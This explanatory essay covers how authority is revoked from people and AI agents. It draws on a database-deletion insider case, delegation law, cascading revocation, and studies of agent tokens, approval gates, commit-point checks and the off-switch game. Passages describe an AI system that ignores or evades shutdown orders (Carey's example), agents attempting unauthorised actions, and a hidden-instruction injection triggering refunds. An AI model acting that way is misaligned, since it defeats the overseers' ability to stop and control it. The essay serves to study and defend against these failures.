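| 4:50 p.m. | The company dismisses the brothers. Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection stop working |
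| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb connects and tells his brother that he still has access |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and orders its deletion |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

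Muneeb Akhter pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The wire fraud charges concerned a separate scheme involving stolen passwords. On 7 May, a jury convicted his brother Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The Justice Department said Sohaib faced up to 21 years in prison and would be sentenced on 9 September. Its case page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but not which brother it is for.

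Faster expiry could have prevented the deletions, but only if the company had also remembered to stop renewing Muneeb's credential. If it had stopped at 4:50, a 5-minute credential would have expired by 4:55, just before the first deletion. A 60-minute credential could have lasted until 5:50, long enough for nearly all the deletions.

The company could have reduced this risk by linking every account to its staff records, so that dismissing an employee closed all of that person's accounts. It could also have suspended both men's access before the meeting began. Engineers are drafting an OAuth standard, Global Token Revocation, that would let an organisation cancel all of a user's tokens at a service with one request. None of these measures would have affected the files already on Muneeb's laptop, which he could copy without connecting to the company's network.

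## What happens to authority the agent has passed on?

The manufacturer let its buyer appoint a deputy to do some of the ordering. Suppose she has done so, and the deputy has let a clerk reorder screws and packaging. This is a delegation chain, a series of grants in which each agent passes on some of its authority to the next. If the buyer retires, the manufacturer will probably want the deputy to carry on, because the factory still needs parts. If the manufacturer dismisses her for taking commissions, it has reason to doubt the deputy she picked. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, draws the same contrast between an employee who changes jobs and one who has abused her rights.

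### Deputies in agency law

Under the American Law Institute's rules, the deputy is a subagent. The buyer may appoint him only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so, and she is responsible to the manufacturer for what he does. He is also the manufacturer's agent, so the manufacturer can dismiss him directly.

Under Indian law, when an agent's authority ends, so does that of every subagent she appointed, subject to the Contract Act's other rules on termination, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 210 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872*. Until then, a properly appointed subagent binds the principal as if the principal had appointed him, under the section reproduced in the Income Tax Department's *Representation of principal by sub-agent properly appointed*.

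Some of the people an agent brings in are the principal's own agents, not subagents. Indian Kanoon's *Section 194 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872* gives the example of a client who tells a solicitor to sell an estate by auction and employ an auctioneer. The auctioneer is the client's own agent, so dismissing the solicitor should not by itself stop the sale.

Under New Zealand's *Legislation Act 2019* (NZLII, 2019), a delegation by the Chief Parliamentary Counsel, who heads the office that drafts the country's laws, continues after that person leaves office as if the successor had made it. It can be revoked in writing at any time. A manufacturer could adopt the same rule for when a buyer retires, so that her deputy keeps the delegated authority unless her replacement withdraws it.

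### Cascading revocation in databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) addresses the same problem in System R, an IBM database shared by many users. Anyone who creates a table can let others read or change it, and can choose whether they may pass those rights on. Revoking a grant must leave the records as if the grant "had never occurred". If the manufacturer withdraws the buyer's access to a table of orders, the deputy she shared it with loses access too, because without her own access she couldn't have given him any. A revocation that also removes dependent grants is called a cascade.

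The deputy should keep his access if he also has it from an independent source. But it isn't enough for the database to check whether he holds another grant. Suppose the buyer shares the table with the deputy, and he grants the same access back to her. If the manufacturer then revokes her access, each still holds a grant from the other, although neither has any authority left to give.

Griffiths and Wade solved this by numbering grants in the order they were made. When someone loses a grant, the database finds her earliest remaining grant that lets her pass on the same right, and deletes every grant of that right she made before it. The buyer's only remaining grant came from the deputy, after she had made her grant to him, so the database deletes her grant to him. He then has nothing to support his grant to her, so the database deletes that too.

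Who keeps access can therefore depend on the order of events. Suppose that in January the sales director gives the buyer the right to delete orders, in February the buyer passes it to the deputy, and in March the finance director also grants it to the buyer. If the sales director then revokes the January grant, the buyer can still delete orders but the deputy can't, because in February the buyer had the right only from the sales director.

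If the buyer had repeated her grant to the deputy in April, he should have kept the right, since by then she also had it from the finance director. But System R recorded only the earlier of two identical grants, so it would not have recorded the April one. In 1978, Ronald Fagin showed that the original rules could deny people rights they should have had. He corrected the rules by recording repeated grants separately, and proved that the new version worked.

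The sales director might not want the deputy to keep the right even with the finance director's support. She also can't predict whether the deputy will keep it, because she can't see the buyer's other grants. Griffiths and Wade therefore let her attach a label to her grant. Anything the buyer passes on under that label ends when she revokes her grant, whatever other rights the buyer has.

Cascading revocation makes more sense when the buyer is corrupt than when the buyer is retiring. In *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) added a revocation that doesn't cascade, so an administrator can revoke the buyer's authority and leave the deputy's in place.

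### Choosing how far a revocation reaches

In a 2001 paper, Hagström and colleagues classified these options by whether a revocation affects people further down the chain (propagation), overrides other people's grants to the same person (dominance), and blocks future grants (resilience). Cramer and colleagues later refined this classification.

A small network illustrates all three. The manufacturer authorises the buyer, who authorises a deputy and a warehouse manager. The warehouse manager also authorises the deputy, who authorises the clerk. The buyer now wants to remove the deputy.

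| What the buyer revokes | Deputy | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own grant to the deputy | Keeps his authority through the warehouse manager | Keeps his authority |
| Her grant and the warehouse manager's, without propagation | Loses his authority | Keeps his authority |
| Her grant and the warehouse manager's, with propagation | Loses his authority | Loses his authority |
| The same, with a block on new grants | Loses his authority, and a new grant from the warehouse manager has no effect | Loses his authority |

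The buyer can override the warehouse manager because his authority comes from her. She couldn't override the manufacturer in the same way, so if the manufacturer authorised the deputy directly, the deputy could go on ordering despite her block.

Systems can also settle such conflicts by other rules. If a block always won, the buyer could overrule her own employer. If the newest decision won, the warehouse manager could undo her block the next day. *Revocation in the privilege calculus*, which applies the classification to certificates of authority, uses propagation and dominance but not resilience.

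Blocks become harder to manage when several people issue them. Cramer and colleagues found that two earlier definitions of who has access could let a person in even when every chain leading to that person included someone who had blocked them. A safe definition exists, but working out who has access under it is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the network grows. The problem becomes manageable if the system limits the length of chains or arranges everyone in a single hierarchy. The difficulty might be noticeable in a network where thousands of AI agents can authorise and block one another, though perhaps not in a company with a dozen buyers.

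### When a deputy has two sources of authority

AI agents often share helpers, so one helper may hold authority from several agents at once. Suppose the manufacturer runs a purchasing agent and a maintenance agent, and both authorise the same price-checking agent, which authorises a currency converter. If the purchasing agent withdraws its grant, the price checker should still be able to work for the maintenance agent.

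A simple cascade follows the chain down from the withdrawn grant and cuts off both the price checker and the converter. This is over-revocation, because two agents lose authority they should have kept. The opposite mistake, under-revocation, can occur when a chain crosses from one company to another. If the purchasing agent were the price checker's only source of authority and another company ran the converter, a cascade confined to the manufacturer's records would stop the price checker but not the converter.

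Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that avoids both mistakes. They draw the grants as a network G that starts from one or more roots, which are sources of authority that everyone accepts. Let reach(G) be all the agents that a chain of valid grants connects to a root. When a principal withdraws a grant e, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

that is, everyone connected to a root before the withdrawal but not after it. An agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn grant. In the example, the price checker and the converter both stay connected through the maintenance agent, so neither loses anything.

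Unlike System R's rule, VERA's ignores the order of the grants. The deputy who lost the right to delete orders would keep it under VERA, since a valid chain still runs from the finance director through the buyer to him. VERA's rule is more convenient when people leave for innocent reasons, but System R's is more cautious because it doesn't let a later grant to the buyer preserve a right she passed on earlier.

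If a principal withdraws several grants at once, the system has to remove all of them before it checks which agents are still connected. Withdrawing only one of the two grants to the price checker cuts nobody off, but withdrawing both cuts off the price checker and the converter. A program that worked out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combined the results would revoke nobody. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut in random networks on almost 40,000 sets of two to four grants to the same agent, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

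They also ran workflows in LangGraph, a popular tool for building systems of AI agents. In 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. Across 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single grant, a simple cascade cut off the right agents 36% of the time, and a cascade confined to one organisation did so 49% of the time. VERA's rule was always right because it was also used to define the right answer. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the figures show that these errors can be common but don't measure how often they occur in business use.

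Liu and colleagues assume that any one valid source of authority is enough, but some permissions need several. If a $50,000 order required approval from both the purchasing agent and the finance department, withdrawing either approval should stop it, and VERA's rule would wrongly let the order through. The rule also doesn't suit cases where the deputy himself is suspected of fraud. The manufacturer would then need to revoke every grant he holds, including those from people it still trusts.

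### Same permissions now, different permissions later

Applying a rule like VERA's requires more than a list of current permissions. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that two histories can produce identical current permissions but require opposite answers after the same revocation.

Suppose an owner authorises an agent, u, and u authorises another agent, v. In a second scenario, the owner also authorises v directly. Both agents have access in either scenario, so a list of current permissions looks the same. In both, the owner then revokes u's authority.

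| Grants before the revocation | Access now | v's access after the owner revokes u |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to u; u to v | u and v | Lost |
| Owner to u; owner to v; u to v | u and v | Kept |

A system that stores only "u and v have access" can't determine which answer is right. It must also record who granted what to whom.

This affects how much the system has to store. If nobody can revoke anything, an agent that has access will always have it, so the system needs only one yes-or-no entry per agent for each permission. The record grows in proportion to N, the number of agents other than the owner.

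With unrestricted revocation, each of the N agents might have received the permission from the owner or from any of the other N − 1 agents, which makes N² possible grants. Choi and colleagues show that the record has to grow in proportion to N² even if cascades delete every grant that has lost its support. Their proof begins with a single chain from the owner through all the agents. Anyone in the chain may also authorise someone further along it, but these shortcuts don't change who has access. But each shortcut can affect access later, because it would be its recipient's only support if all the other grants to that recipient were revoked. With 10 agents there are 45 possible shortcuts, so about 35 trillion different histories produce the same current permissions.

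For 1,000 agents and one permission, the record is still small, since N² is a million yes-or-no entries, or about 125 kilobytes. A system could shrink it by allowing each agent only one grantor and storing just that grantor's name. But v could then no longer hold authority from both the owner and u, and if the system had recorded u as the grantor, v would lose access when u did.

The record also has to determine what happens when authority is restored. Suppose the manufacturer suspends the buyer during an audit and then clears her. The deputy's authority returns with hers if the system kept her grant to him, but she has to appoint him again if a cascade deleted it. Keeping the grants seems better for a suspension, because the manufacturer expects to restore the buyer's authority if the audit finds nothing.

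### Can a language model keep the record?

An AI agent that runs other agents might try to track their permissions in its own notes. Choi and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, using pairs of cases like those of u and v. The two cases in a pair had the same current permissions, later revocation and final question, but opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it got both right.

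Four models first worked from history extracts of at most 256 tokens (roughly 200 words). Three got none of the 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When the models also received a trusted decision on whether the current request was allowed, three got all 16 right and the fourth got 15.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history and none with short extracts. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so nobody could have answered both cases correctly. These results don't show that the models reasoned badly, because the extracts could omit the grants that mattered and the trusted decision contained the answer.

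A further test is more worrying for anyone who relies on an agent's notes. Two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, read the events a few at a time and updated their own notes, which had enough room for a complete record. They got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right, compared with 94 and 88 when the researchers gave them an exact record. Some notes left out a grant that other grants depended on. In other cases the notes contained enough information, but the model still answered wrongly.

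A principal should therefore keep the record of grants outside the language model, in a program that applies fixed rules and checks each action before it takes effect. In separate runs, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions under a system that only advised it and eight under a system that enforced the record. The advisory system let all eight through, while the enforcing system blocked all eight, even though the model's judgement was no better.

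*Overlaying Governance* describes a similar arrangement, in which each request is decided on arrival using a shared network of users, agents and grants. A record kept outside the model can still be inaccurate, because someone has to enter every grant and revocation. A deputy whom the buyer authorised by email, for example, will be missing unless someone adds them.

### Tokens that agents pass on offline

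Some credentials let an agent pass on authority without contacting the issuer. One is the macaroon, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Its holder can add restrictions and hand the result to someone else. The purchasing agent could take a token for orders up to $10,000, lower the limit to $500 and give it to a helper. A supplier that shares the issuer's key can check that the new token is genuine. Delegating this way is fast and works during an outage, but the manufacturer may never learn that the helper exists.

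That makes the helper's token hard to recall. The manufacturer can't put the helper on a revocation list if it doesn't know the helper exists. It could cancel the purchasing agent's original token, but every token derived from it would then fail, including those of helpers that had done nothing wrong. Switching off a forwarder that the agent has shared has the same effect. Adding tokens for each step doesn't solve the problem, because a token's contents are fixed once the issuer has created it, as *Overlaying Governance* points out.

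A supplier that checks tokens offline also learns of a revocation only when the news reaches it. Liu and colleagues suggest adding this delay to the token's lifetime when calculating how long the agent could keep acting after the revocation, because it could obtain a fresh token just before the news arrives. With a 60-minute token and a 10-minute delay, an agent that places one order a minute could place up to 70 orders after the revocation, instead of 60. The usual remedies, short token lifetimes and checks with a server, give up some of the benefit of working offline.

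VERA instead records each delegation. When one agent authorises another, the organisation running the first signs the grant, and the organisation running the second signs an updated list of all the grants its agent has accepted. A supplier with these records can work out offline who has lost authority, and can detect a missing grant. The supplier still can't act on a revocation it hasn't received, and the method doesn't protect against an organisation that signs contradictory lists.

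A simpler option for a manufacturer with only a few helpers is to forbid its agents to pass on their tokens, issue a separate token to each helper, and tell suppliers to accept each token only from the helper named in it. The manufacturer can then cut off one helper without affecting the others, but its agents can't bring in a new helper while the issuer can't be reached.

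## Does revocation stop actions already under way?

Suppose the manufacturer dismisses its buyer on Monday, and on Tuesday she orders $8,000 of bearings in its name. She knows she has no authority left. But the supplier has filled her orders for three years and nobody has told it about the dismissal, so the manufacturer will probably have to pay.

An agent has apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that she may act for the principal. Under the American Law Institute's rules, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end her apparent authority, which lasts as long as the outsider's belief remains reasonable. Lawyers call this lingering apparent authority.

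The agent can't create that belief alone. In the English case *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director acted as a property company's managing director, although the board had never appointed him to that role, and hired a firm of architects. The company had to pay the architects because the board knew he was acting as managing director and let him continue. The manufacturer has given its supplier a similar assurance by paying the buyer's invoices for three years.

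The rule puts the loss on the party that could more easily have prevented it. The manufacturer knows when it dismisses the buyer and can write to its suppliers the same day. Without the rule, a careful supplier would have to phone the manufacturer before every delivery. The manufacturer can try to recover the $8,000 from the buyer, who had no right to place the order, but she may not have the money.

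A principal can protect itself by notifying the outsiders who have dealt with the agent and publishing a notice for everyone else. If the manufacturer writes to only 19 of its 20 suppliers, the twentieth may still be able to hold it to an order from the dismissed buyer. A supplier can't rely on the buyer's apparent authority if it has heard about the dismissal or has good reason to be suspicious, such as a request to deliver the bearings to her home. It is less clear how courts will apply these rules to AI agents, but if the manufacturer leaves an agent's login working, a supplier has much the same reason to accept the agent's order.

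### Orders that are already in the queue

Software can still carry out an agent's order after the agent's authority has been revoked, even if everyone knows about the revocation. AI agents often hand work to other programs, for example by leaving a message in a queue, reserving stock or scheduling a payment for midnight, and the program that finishes the job may never check the agent's token again.

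Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which an agent appears to have stopped but hasn't. In the manufacturer's version of this case, a purchasing agent and a maintenance agent share a program that confirms orders. The purchasing agent reserves 40 motors and queues a message asking the shared program to confirm them. The manufacturer then cancels the purchasing task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the shared program later processes it and turns the reservation into an order.

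| What the manufacturer sees | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A cancellation notice | A service accepted the request to cancel, or tried to carry it out | Work that has already started may finish, as may work passed to helpers |
| The agent's process has exited | That one program has stopped | Queues, scheduled jobs and programs elsewhere may carry on |
| The token no longer works | The issuer has stopped accepting that token | Other tokens obtained with it may still work, and services may finish jobs they have already accepted |
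| A service reports no pending work | That service had nothing left to do when it checked | A message may be on its way from another service |

A cancellation notice is easy to misread as proof that an action has stopped. Two common standards for AI agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, define cancellation as a request that the receiving system tries to carry out, because remote work may already have gone too far to stop. Even a program on the user's own computer can report a stop that hasn't happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes pressing the stop key during a 30-second command in a coding tool that Joshi had built. The tool immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and made its change.

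Shutting down the shared program would prevent the order for motors, but it would also stop the maintenance agent's orders. Zhu and Wang propose a more selective method. The manufacturer first retires the purchasing agent's authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that can complete an order then installs a fence, a rule that rejects anything relying on the retired authority. The services also account for every message in transit between them. The shared program can keep working for the maintenance agent. It could also confirm the motors if the maintenance agent has its own authority to order them and the system explicitly reauthorises the job under that authority.

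Zhu and Wang tested the method on a local system, with harmless records in place of real orders. In each main comparison, a worker program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The action went ahead in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in the one run that retired the authority without a fence. The fence blocked it in both runs that used one. These runs are too few to show how often late actions occur, but they show why retiring the authority isn't enough. An action already scheduled has to meet the new rule where it takes effect.

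### A pause that stops only one action

A human supervisor may also approve or reject an agent's actions one at a time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether six open-source frameworks for building AI agents hold back actions while they wait for that decision. Five can request approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, requests human review only after the action.

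Khan wrote small test programs that started two actions in the same step, one of which paused for approval. The programs used no language model and recorded exactly when each action took effect. In all five frameworks with an approval gate, the other action went ahead during the pause. If a purchasing agent requested approval for a deposit and placed the order in parallel, the order could go through before the manager rejected the deposit.

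Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. A manager who responded faster couldn't have stopped the same-step actions, because they finished before the framework could accept a decision.

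Cancelling a run was unreliable too. In each of the six frameworks, at least one kind of action could take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. In the Python frameworks this happened when the action ran on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt.

Khan doesn't call all of this a bug, since developers often want independent branches to keep running. But Khan objects that describing the feature as pausing a workflow leads users to expect more than it delivers.

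Khan tested whether real models would cause the problem by running four models 300 times each on LangGraph, using three tasks chosen because they were likely to trigger it. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
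| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

The test workflow placed the consequential action on a branch beside the approval request, so the result was almost certain once a model issued its calls together, and it happened every time. The runs therefore measured how often models issue such calls together on tasks that encourage it. The tested models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and those newer models may behave differently.

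Everyday tasks rarely triggered the problem. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, and found 71 groups of calls that included an action needing approval. None had the pattern used in the 1,200 runs, where such an action was combined with a harmless lookup. The models usually looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. However, GPT-4o issued two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 groups, so approving one would not have held back the others.

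The risk depends heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, the model issued both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also trigger simultaneous actions. After reading a customer's message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and Claude did so in 7. A company that relies on its agent's tendency to take one action at a time could lose that protection if it changes the model or the task, or if the agent reads a malicious email.

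Khan's fix is a separate program, SoundGate, that must authorize every action before it takes effect. SoundGate holds an action until someone decides on it, and keeps refusing it after a rejection. While an action is held, other branches can keep reading and calculating. SoundGate also blocks repeats of completed actions and late actions from cancelled runs. With SoundGate, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. In a separate trial on 20 customer service tasks, it let through all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

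These results hold only for actions that go through SoundGate, and a developer who forgets to connect a tool leaves a way around it. Khan therefore also tested setups in which the operating system blocks every network connection except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unchecked. This seems sensible, because a company is much more likely to notice a broken tool than a missing safeguard.

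### Checking authority at the commit point

The commit point is the last moment when a system can still withhold an action. For an email, it might be when the mail server accepts the message, and for an order, when the supplier's database records it. If the system checks permission before the commit point, the permission can be revoked between the check and the action. Suppose a program confirms at 10:00:00 that the purchasing agent may order, the manufacturer revokes the permission at 10:00:01, and the program places the order at 10:00:02. The order is unauthorised even though the check was correct when it was made.

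Santos-Grueiro, in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, makes the check and the action a single indivisible step, so that a revocation can't fall between them. If one database holds both the permissions and the orders, it can lock the agent's permission while it checks it and records the order. The database refuses the order if the revocation came first; otherwise, the order was authorised when it took effect.

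In three small test systems, Santos-Grueiro compared rechecking authority before an action with a combined check, made within the action itself. When authority changed just after the recheck, the recheck allowed all three affected actions, while the combined check refused them. The combined check also allowed all 12 properly authorised actions. Santos-Grueiro separately tested how models respond when they learn that an approval is no longer valid, but the combined check works whether or not the model notices.

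The check also has to compare the approval with the exact action. Suppose a manager approves an order based on a supplier's seventh quote. The supplier then issues an eighth, and the manager approves that too but later withdraws the second approval. A program might check separately whether any approval is live and whether the agent is using the latest quote. An order using the eighth quote would pass both checks, even though the only live approval is for the seventh. Santos-Grueiro's method requires a single approval to meet every condition, so it refuses the order.

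Several conditions have to hold for the method to work:

- Every action that needs authority passes through the check.
- Nothing can come between the check and the action.
- The rules list every fact that matters, such as the price, the supplier and the delivery address.
- The record of permissions is current and comes from a source the agent can't alter.

The last condition is difficult to meet when different organisations hold the permissions and the orders, because a supplier's database can't lock a record on the manufacturer's server. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the manufacturer's server issues a reservation that authorises one exact order, once, for a short time. The supplier uses up the reservation as it records the order. If the manufacturer revokes the permission after issuing a reservation, the order can still go through until the reservation expires. With a 10-second reservation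 and clocks that may each be wrong by half a second, the order could go through up to 11 seconds after the server issued the reservation.

Shorter reservations reduce this risk but can block legitimate work. In one test, 16 workers sent their requests through the same program and took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost none finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When each worker had its own program and its own record to change, more than 95% finished in time. A manufacturer that needs revocation to take effect immediately would have to make the reservations revocable or have the two systems commit each order together.

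A revocation also takes time to reach the place where the action happens. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a system for groups of AI agents in which stop commands and final checks use the same lock, so a device command can't be carried out between them. But the slowest 1% of stop commands to the busiest site took 2.3 seconds or more. An action that committed in that time would have passed a check that worked correctly but used an out-of-date record.

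Whether revocation stops an action already under way can depend on whose permission the principal revokes. In one smart-home test, a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule for a lamp, and an alarm went off 15 seconds after the assistant began work. Blocking the planner's output at that point still let through an average of 13 faulty lamp commands per run, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Revoking the assistant's permission to control devices stopped all of these commands without interrupting an unrelated automation. Similarly, a manufacturer that finds an error in its price-checking agent may need to hold the purchasing agent's orders too.

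### Services that reveal nothing about pending work

Suppose a supplier's website has a cancel button but doesn't list pending orders and can't block orders made under an old permission. When the manufacturer clicks the button, the site displays "cancelled" even if a delayed order is still waiting to go through. The manufacturer can't tell from this message whether there is anything left to stop.

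Zhu and Wang use this comparison to prove that nobody can reliably certify such a service as stopped. An inspector who sees the same evidence in both cases has to give the same answer. Answering "stopped" is wrong whenever an order is waiting, but never answering "stopped" misses the cases in which the service really has stopped. Better software can't solve this problem because the evidence doesn't contain the necessary information. In Zhu and Wang's system, the correct verdict is "indeterminate", however long the inspector waits.

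That is the right standard for a certificate, but a manufacturer may be able to act with less certainty. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an order is pending, and that 95% of pending orders would appear within a day. After a day without an order, the chance falls to about 0.6%, which may be low enough if the order is for a box of screws. But the manufacturer needs to know how long the supplier's pending orders usually take to appear, and it can't easily estimate this if the service reveals nothing.

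The supplier could solve the problem by providing a complete list of pending orders, a way to reject those made under a retired permission, or a deadline after which pending orders reliably lapse. A manufacturer can ask for one of these before it connects an AI agent to the site. If the supplier refuses, the manufacturer could keep that agent's spending limit low or have a person place the orders.

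### Effects that revocation can't undo

Revocation can't recall an email that somebody has read or a payment that the recipient has withdrawn. A principal can only compensate for the effect afterwards or delay the next action long enough to stop it.

Compensation means taking a new action to offset an old one, such as refunding a customer or returning parts. Database designers have planned such reversals since the 1980s, in sequences called sagas. If the manufacturer orders parts and books a lorry, and the deposit then fails, the system cancels the lorry, then the parts. Compensation may not fully undo the original action. For example, a supplier that charges 15% for returns would keep $1,500 of a $10,000 order.

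Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate job that needs its own authority. A manufacturer that revokes all of its agent's authority at once therefore leaves the agent unable to cancel the orders it has placed. If the agent is honest and the manufacturer is only changing its plans, the manufacturer could narrow the agent's authority to cancelling orders. If the manufacturer suspects the agent of fraud, it should give the job of cancelling them to someone else.

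Delay works better for actions that can wait. Suppose the purchasing agent places one order a minute, and each order stays in an outbox for 30 minutes before it goes to the supplier. If the manufacturer revokes the agent's permission, it can still stop the last 30 orders. The outbox has to check the permission again when it releases each order, or orders will keep going out after the revocation. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem within half an hour, and it makes every legitimate order arrive half an hour later. Khan mentions Atomix, a system that delays the actions it can hold back and compensates for those it can't.

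Some transactions have a natural place for the delay. A card payment often begins with an authorisation, which sets the money aside, and ends with a capture, which takes it. Khan suggests requiring human approval for whichever stage can't be reversed, which here would usually be the capture. If the manager refuses, the money stays in the account, although it may be unavailable until somebody cancels the authorisation.

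Neither method helps much once an agent has disclosed a secret. If the purchasing agent emails the payroll file to a supplier, the manufacturer can ask the supplier to delete it but can't be sure that nobody kept a copy. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover information that has already left the system. To protect the file, the manufacturer has to check the agent's authority before the email goes out or deny the agent access to the file.

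## Do AI agents comply when authority is withdrawn?

Suppose the manufacturer withdraws its AI agent's permission to place orders. If the supplier checks that permission at the commit point, the next order fails whatever the agent does. If nobody checks it, the manufacturer has only asked the agent to stop, and the result depends on whether the agent notices the request and honours it.

Compliance is useful even when there is a reliable check, because an agent that doesn't accept the withdrawal will keep trying and may reach a tool that nobody remembered to protect. An agent that complies can also report what it has finished and carry on with work it is still allowed to do.

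### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when an AI system would have a reason to let a person stop it. The robot in the paper's model aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

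Suppose the manufacturer's AI agent could sign a supply contract today. The contract is worth +10 to the manufacturer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The agent can't tell which, but the manufacturer can. If the agent signs at once, the expected value is

0.6·10 − 0.4·10 = 2.

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, the manufacturer approves a good contract and stops a bad one, so the expected value is

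0.6·10 + 0.4·0 = 6.

The agent therefore does better by waiting. It defers not because it could lose its authority, as under the deterrence condition, but because its goal is for the manufacturer to do well and it can learn from the manufacturer's decision whether the contract is good. It would learn nothing from a power cut at a random moment, so it would not have this reason to accept one.

Now suppose the manufacturer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the contract is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

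0.6·(1 − e)·10 − 0.4·e·10 = 6 − 10e.

This falls to 2 when e is 0.4. If the manufacturer errs more often than that, the agent should sign without asking.

More generally, let p be the agent's probability that the contract is good, and suppose p is at least one half. Signing is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better when e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the agent's chance of being wrong if it signs, the agent defers only if the manufacturer is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

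| Agent's probability that the contract is good | Value of signing at once | Value of waiting for a manufacturer that never errs | Error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain what its manufacturer wants gains nothing by waiting for the manufacturer's decision, and loses if the manufacturer might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a game in which the human first signals what she wants. When her reasoning is imperfect, the agent will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain what she wants.

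Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly confident in its own judgment would use the same reasoning to bypass a competent adult.

A developer could make the agent less sure of itself, but the agent may then make worse decisions. Suppose the contract is good with probability 0.9, the manufacturer errs 20% of the time, and the developer has set the agent to believe the probability is only 0.6. The agent will wait, which has a true expected value of 7, although signing would have a value of 8. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

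### Objections to the game

The argument for waiting depends on several assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about the family of models that includes this game, identifies three: the game is played once, the human is rational and her feedback is free. For example, if asking the manufacturer reduced the payoff by 5 whatever the manufacturer decided, waiting would be worth 1 and signing would still be worth 2. An agent also has less reason to wait if it expects a rival to take the contract in the meantime. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer alone still defer together.

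*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, in which case the information in the manufacturer's answer gives it no reason to wait. Or the agent might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences from their decisions, in which case it might misread the answer.

A more basic objection is that the agent may be wrong about what is valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one AI system in ten has a sign error in its formula for human values. In half of those cases, the error makes an action that loses 50 units of value look like a gain of 54. The human orders the system to shut down, but it carries on because the action wouldn't look bad under any interpretation of the order. This happens 5% of the time, so the average loss is 2.5, which is more than the human could gain even if everything else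 went perfectly.

Carey then adds code that forces the system to obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates. The human can now get an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situation where the order would reach it, it does, and the average is negative again.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. That is true, but people most need an off switch when the rest of the system has gone wrong. Carey would therefore prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the system's whole account of human values. The same reasoning favours checking an AI agent's permissions outside the model.

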